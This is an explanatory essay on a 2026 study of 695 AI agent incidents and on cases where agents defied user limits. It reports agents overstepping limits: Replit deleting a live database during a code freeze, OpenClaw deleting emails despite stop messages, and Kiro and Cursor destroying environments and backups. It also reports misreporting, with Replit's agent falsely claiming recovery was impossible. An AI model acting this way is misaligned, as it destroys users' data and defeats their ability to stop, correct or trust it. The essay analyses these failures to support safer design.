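Agents sometimes do what a user has explicitly told them not to do. When the damage is large or the user is well known, the press may report the case, and it may then enter a public database of AI failures. These reports can show where the limit was stored, how it failed, and whether anyone could stop or undo the result.

### Sorting 695 incidents

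Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched the 3,754 records in two such databases for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and "agent" or "bot" in the title. This gave 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They checked each against the news reports behind it and kept 695 in which a deployed system had failed in its interactions with the people using or encountering it.

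Of 280 records the search had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests it missed about 230 among all 2,775. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the missing records probably affect the counts more than the categories.

Wang and colleagues developed 12 "failure modes" from the incidents, and one incident can involve several. They also coded autonomy as low if a person took part in each contribution the system made, and high if the system led while the person only delegated, approved or observed. There were 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents. They define an agent broadly, so many of the low-autonomy incidents involve chatbots or voice assistants. The systems in the high-autonomy incidents are closer to agents that send messages and change files, although even these incidents include a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot.

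Six of the modes concern limits:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | All (of 695) | Low autonomy (of 453) | High autonomy (of 242) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent does more, or reaches further, than the user asked | 261 | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Insufficient control | The user cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
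| Overextended authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Failed stop or handoff | An attempt to stop the agent or transfer control does not work | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or properly correct the result | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Boundary violation is the most common of the 12 modes. It includes actions nobody requested, as when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31. It also includes cases where an agent takes a task too far. For example, after a volunteer rejected a coding agent's contribution to a software project, the agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Insufficient control covers agents that ignore a rule set beforehand.

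All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy but take different forms. A low-autonomy boundary violation is usually confined to a single output. For example, one student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot and got a picture with lighter skin and blue eyes. She could discard the picture, whereas the eggs were already paid for.

Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes how a system fails, but not whether it fails. Their counts do not show how often each kind of system fails, so they cannot support the second part of that claim. The form of a failure can also matter a lot, since most people would prefer a bad headshot to an unwanted purchase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the failure modes from mostly low-autonomy incidents, which may help explain why the high-autonomy incidents needed no new mode.

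The table's clearest contrast is in the row for timely intervention. This partly follows from the definitions, because someone who takes part in every step has more chances to object. It also fits the mechanism Wang and colleagues propose, in which the agent does more between moments of human involvement.

### Replit and the code freeze

When a user sets a limit only by typing it to an agent, nothing in the software enforces it. Jason Lemkin had only this kind of limit in July 2025, when he was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from ordinary-language instructions. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, which runs a community for business-software companies.

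Lemkin had declared a code freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". By SaaStr's count, the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Around the ninth day, it deleted the production database, which held the app's live data, including 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles.

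SaaStr writes that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze. The app also used a single database for development and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. The agent could therefore delete the live data, and the only safeguard was typed instructions. Lemkin could not stop the deletion because he learned of it only after it was complete.

Replit's agent nearly dissuaded the user from attempting a recovery by telling him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Both statements were false, and SaaStr recovered the data. Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that reversed database changes, according to The Stack. A user who relies on the agent to explain the damage may give up on a recovery that would have worked.

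It is less certain why the agent ignored the freeze. SaaStr reports that it "panicked" when its database queries came back empty, which echoes the agent's own explanation. The headline of *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the agent calling the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part". Such explanations and admissions are poor evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible account of its mistake without any record of what led to it. This agent had also just been wrong about the backups.

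Replit did not dispute the deletion. Within 72 hours, according to SaaStr, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, one-click restore, and a mode for planning without making changes. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can view live data for most apps through a read-only copy. It cannot alter the original through that copy, even if it ignores every instruction. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would amount to a real code freeze, so the changes protected the data better than they enforced the limit Lemkin had stated.

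### OpenClaw and the lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an agent running on a Mac mini at her home. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the agent began deleting emails from her main inbox without waiting for her instruction.

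Willison reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and labelled one of its commands a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

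Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes the loss of the entire inbox. Wang and colleagues call the deletion irreversible, but the commands in the screenshot are for moving messages to the trash, from which people can often restore them.

Yue says the size of the real inbox triggered "compaction", which condenses a long conversation into a summary. As in Claude Code, this can drop a boundary the user stated. Compaction happens when the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, fills up. Tom's Hardware explains that the window has to hold both the conversation and all the data the agent is working on, which here included the emails.

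An instruction given at the start is among the oldest material, so the first compaction could drop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the context window holds 150,000 words and an average email has 300. A test inbox of 50 emails would fill a tenth of the window, so weeks of practice might never trigger compaction. A real inbox would fill it after 500 emails. If the summary then recorded that the user wanted old mail archived or deleted, but left out that she wanted to approve it first, the agent would continue with what looked like an authorised task. Nobody has published the actual summary.

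Compaction may not be the only cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already deleted the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, and was unsure of the full cause. The loss of her first instruction also does not explain why the agent ignored four messages she sent while it was deleting. PC Gamer quotes a reply on X claiming that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run, and that a user with several tasks queued has to repeat it. None of Yue's messages consisted of that word alone. If the reply is right, OpenClaw did have an enforced stop, but it depended on exact wording that a person in a hurry might easily miss.

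Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident. Practicing on a copy is still good advice, but the copy has to include whatever could make the real task fail. A full-sized copy of her inbox would probably have triggered compaction, and any mistakes there would have been harmless.

Afterwards, the agent promised to add Yue's request as a permanent rule. The rule will survive compaction if the software gives it to the model again each time, but the agent can still disobey, as Replit's agent did after eleven warnings. If Yue had not let the agent delete or move mail, the limit would have held through the compaction and the missed stop commands, and the agent could still have suggested what to delete.

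### Kiro and the engineer's access

Taking away an agent's access works only if somebody knows how much access it has. In mid-December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The 13-hour interruption in mainland China affected a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending.

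The limits that should have applied to Kiro were in settings, access rights and working practice. No published account mentions an instruction telling it not to delete anything. Amazon told the newspaper that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action. Employees said changes like these normally needed a second person's approval, which the engineers involved had not required. They also said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions. Amazon said the engineer in this case had "broader permissions than expected".

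Amazon publicly disputes the story. It blames user error, namely a misconfigured role (a set of access rights), and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the outage hit one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected Amazon Web Services "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute over that event seems to be about where it occurred.

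Amazon's account and the employees' account are compatible on the main point, which is that the role was too broad and the agent used it. An engineer might hold excessive rights for years without deleting a live environment, because deleting it would never seem a sensible way to fix a bug. An agent that inherits those rights may decide to delete it, so access that was harmless when a person had it can become dangerous without anyone changing a setting. The access was at fault, as Amazon says, but the outage also resulted from the agent's choice.

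Wang and colleagues use the case to show that an agent can bypass a real boundary by inheriting a user's access. In their account, Kiro took on the engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a required two-person sign-off. The evidence that the sign-off was required is weaker than their account suggests. The Financial Times reports that the engineers did not require the second approval, and Amazon made peer review for production access mandatory only afterwards. Before then, the second approval may have been a custom that people could skip, which would make it more like Lemkin's code freeze than an enforced control.

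The reports do not establish whether anyone saw Kiro's plan or was shown a prompt they could have refused. One senior employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention". The service could evidently be restored, but only slowly.

### When enforcement works and the limit still fails

A 2026 case shows more plainly how an enforced limit can permit too much. A Cursor agent was doing routine work for the company PocketOS in a staging environment, a copy used for testing. It used an access token, a digital key, issued for managing web domains, but the token also allowed it to destroy live data. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups in about nine seconds.

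The hosting service enforced its rules correctly, because the token allowed the deletion. People misunderstood what the token covered, much as phone users misjudged what an app permission allowed. No one can read and refuse a command in nine seconds unless the software waits for an answer. The backups were lost too, which removed the most obvious way to recover.

An approval prompt would have helped only if it came before that command. Wang and colleagues list several ways a checkpoint can fail. The agent can skip it, it can be missing for the one operation that matters, or the agent can inherit the authority of the person who was meant to approve. People can also start approving without looking, as happened in the experiments on repeated prompts.

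Whether an action can be undone depends on what it leaves behind. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's cache, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed. Another agent, testing what it could do with a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place. In both cases, the designer would have had to deny the agent those commands or replace them with versions that keep a copy, because an "undo" button added later would not have helped.

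Requested limits are still useful, because no setting can enforce "suggest only what I would be happy to lose". But the part of such a request that concerns serious harm can often be enforced separately. Yue's instruction asked the agent to judge which emails were clutter and told it not to act, and only the first part needed a model to interpret it.

### What incident reports leave out

These cases do not show how often limits fail, because the databases do not count the sessions in which the agent waited as instructed. If people start a million agent sessions a day with an instruction to confirm before acting, a failure rate of one in 10,000 sessions means 100 failures a day, and a rate of one in ten million means one every ten days. A handful of published cases is compatible with either rate.

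The same gap prevents a comparison of failure rates between requested and enforced limits. Even if the databases held three times as many failures of typed instructions as of access controls, typed instructions could still fail less often per use, because people may use them a hundred times as often. The argument for enforcing important limits rests on how enforcement works. For example, giving the agent a read-only copy prevents it from changing the original even when it misunderstands or forgets what the user wanted.

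The press is also more likely to cover some victims than others. Lemkin was posting about his project as he worked, Yue works on AI safety, and Amazon sells the tool it was using. An accountant who loses 200 emails to an agent is unlikely to make the news. Wang and colleagues note that their sources may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and that they rarely include failures that organisations catch internally or that nobody notices. Overreaching actions that a classifier blocks usually leave no public record either.

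Companies also influence the record of incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a later series of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the meeting the documents were prepared for. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. An outsider with only the final version cannot tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing finding.

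The 695 incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are from the later years. Differences between these and the other incidents may therefore be due to newer products or changes in news coverage rather than autonomy.

Better records would remove some of these obstacles. Wang and colleagues found that neither database records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it had taken since a person was last involved, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. Recording the exact limit the user had set and whether the software enforced it would also help. For the Kiro outage, this would show whether the software enforced the two-person rule or people only followed it by custom.
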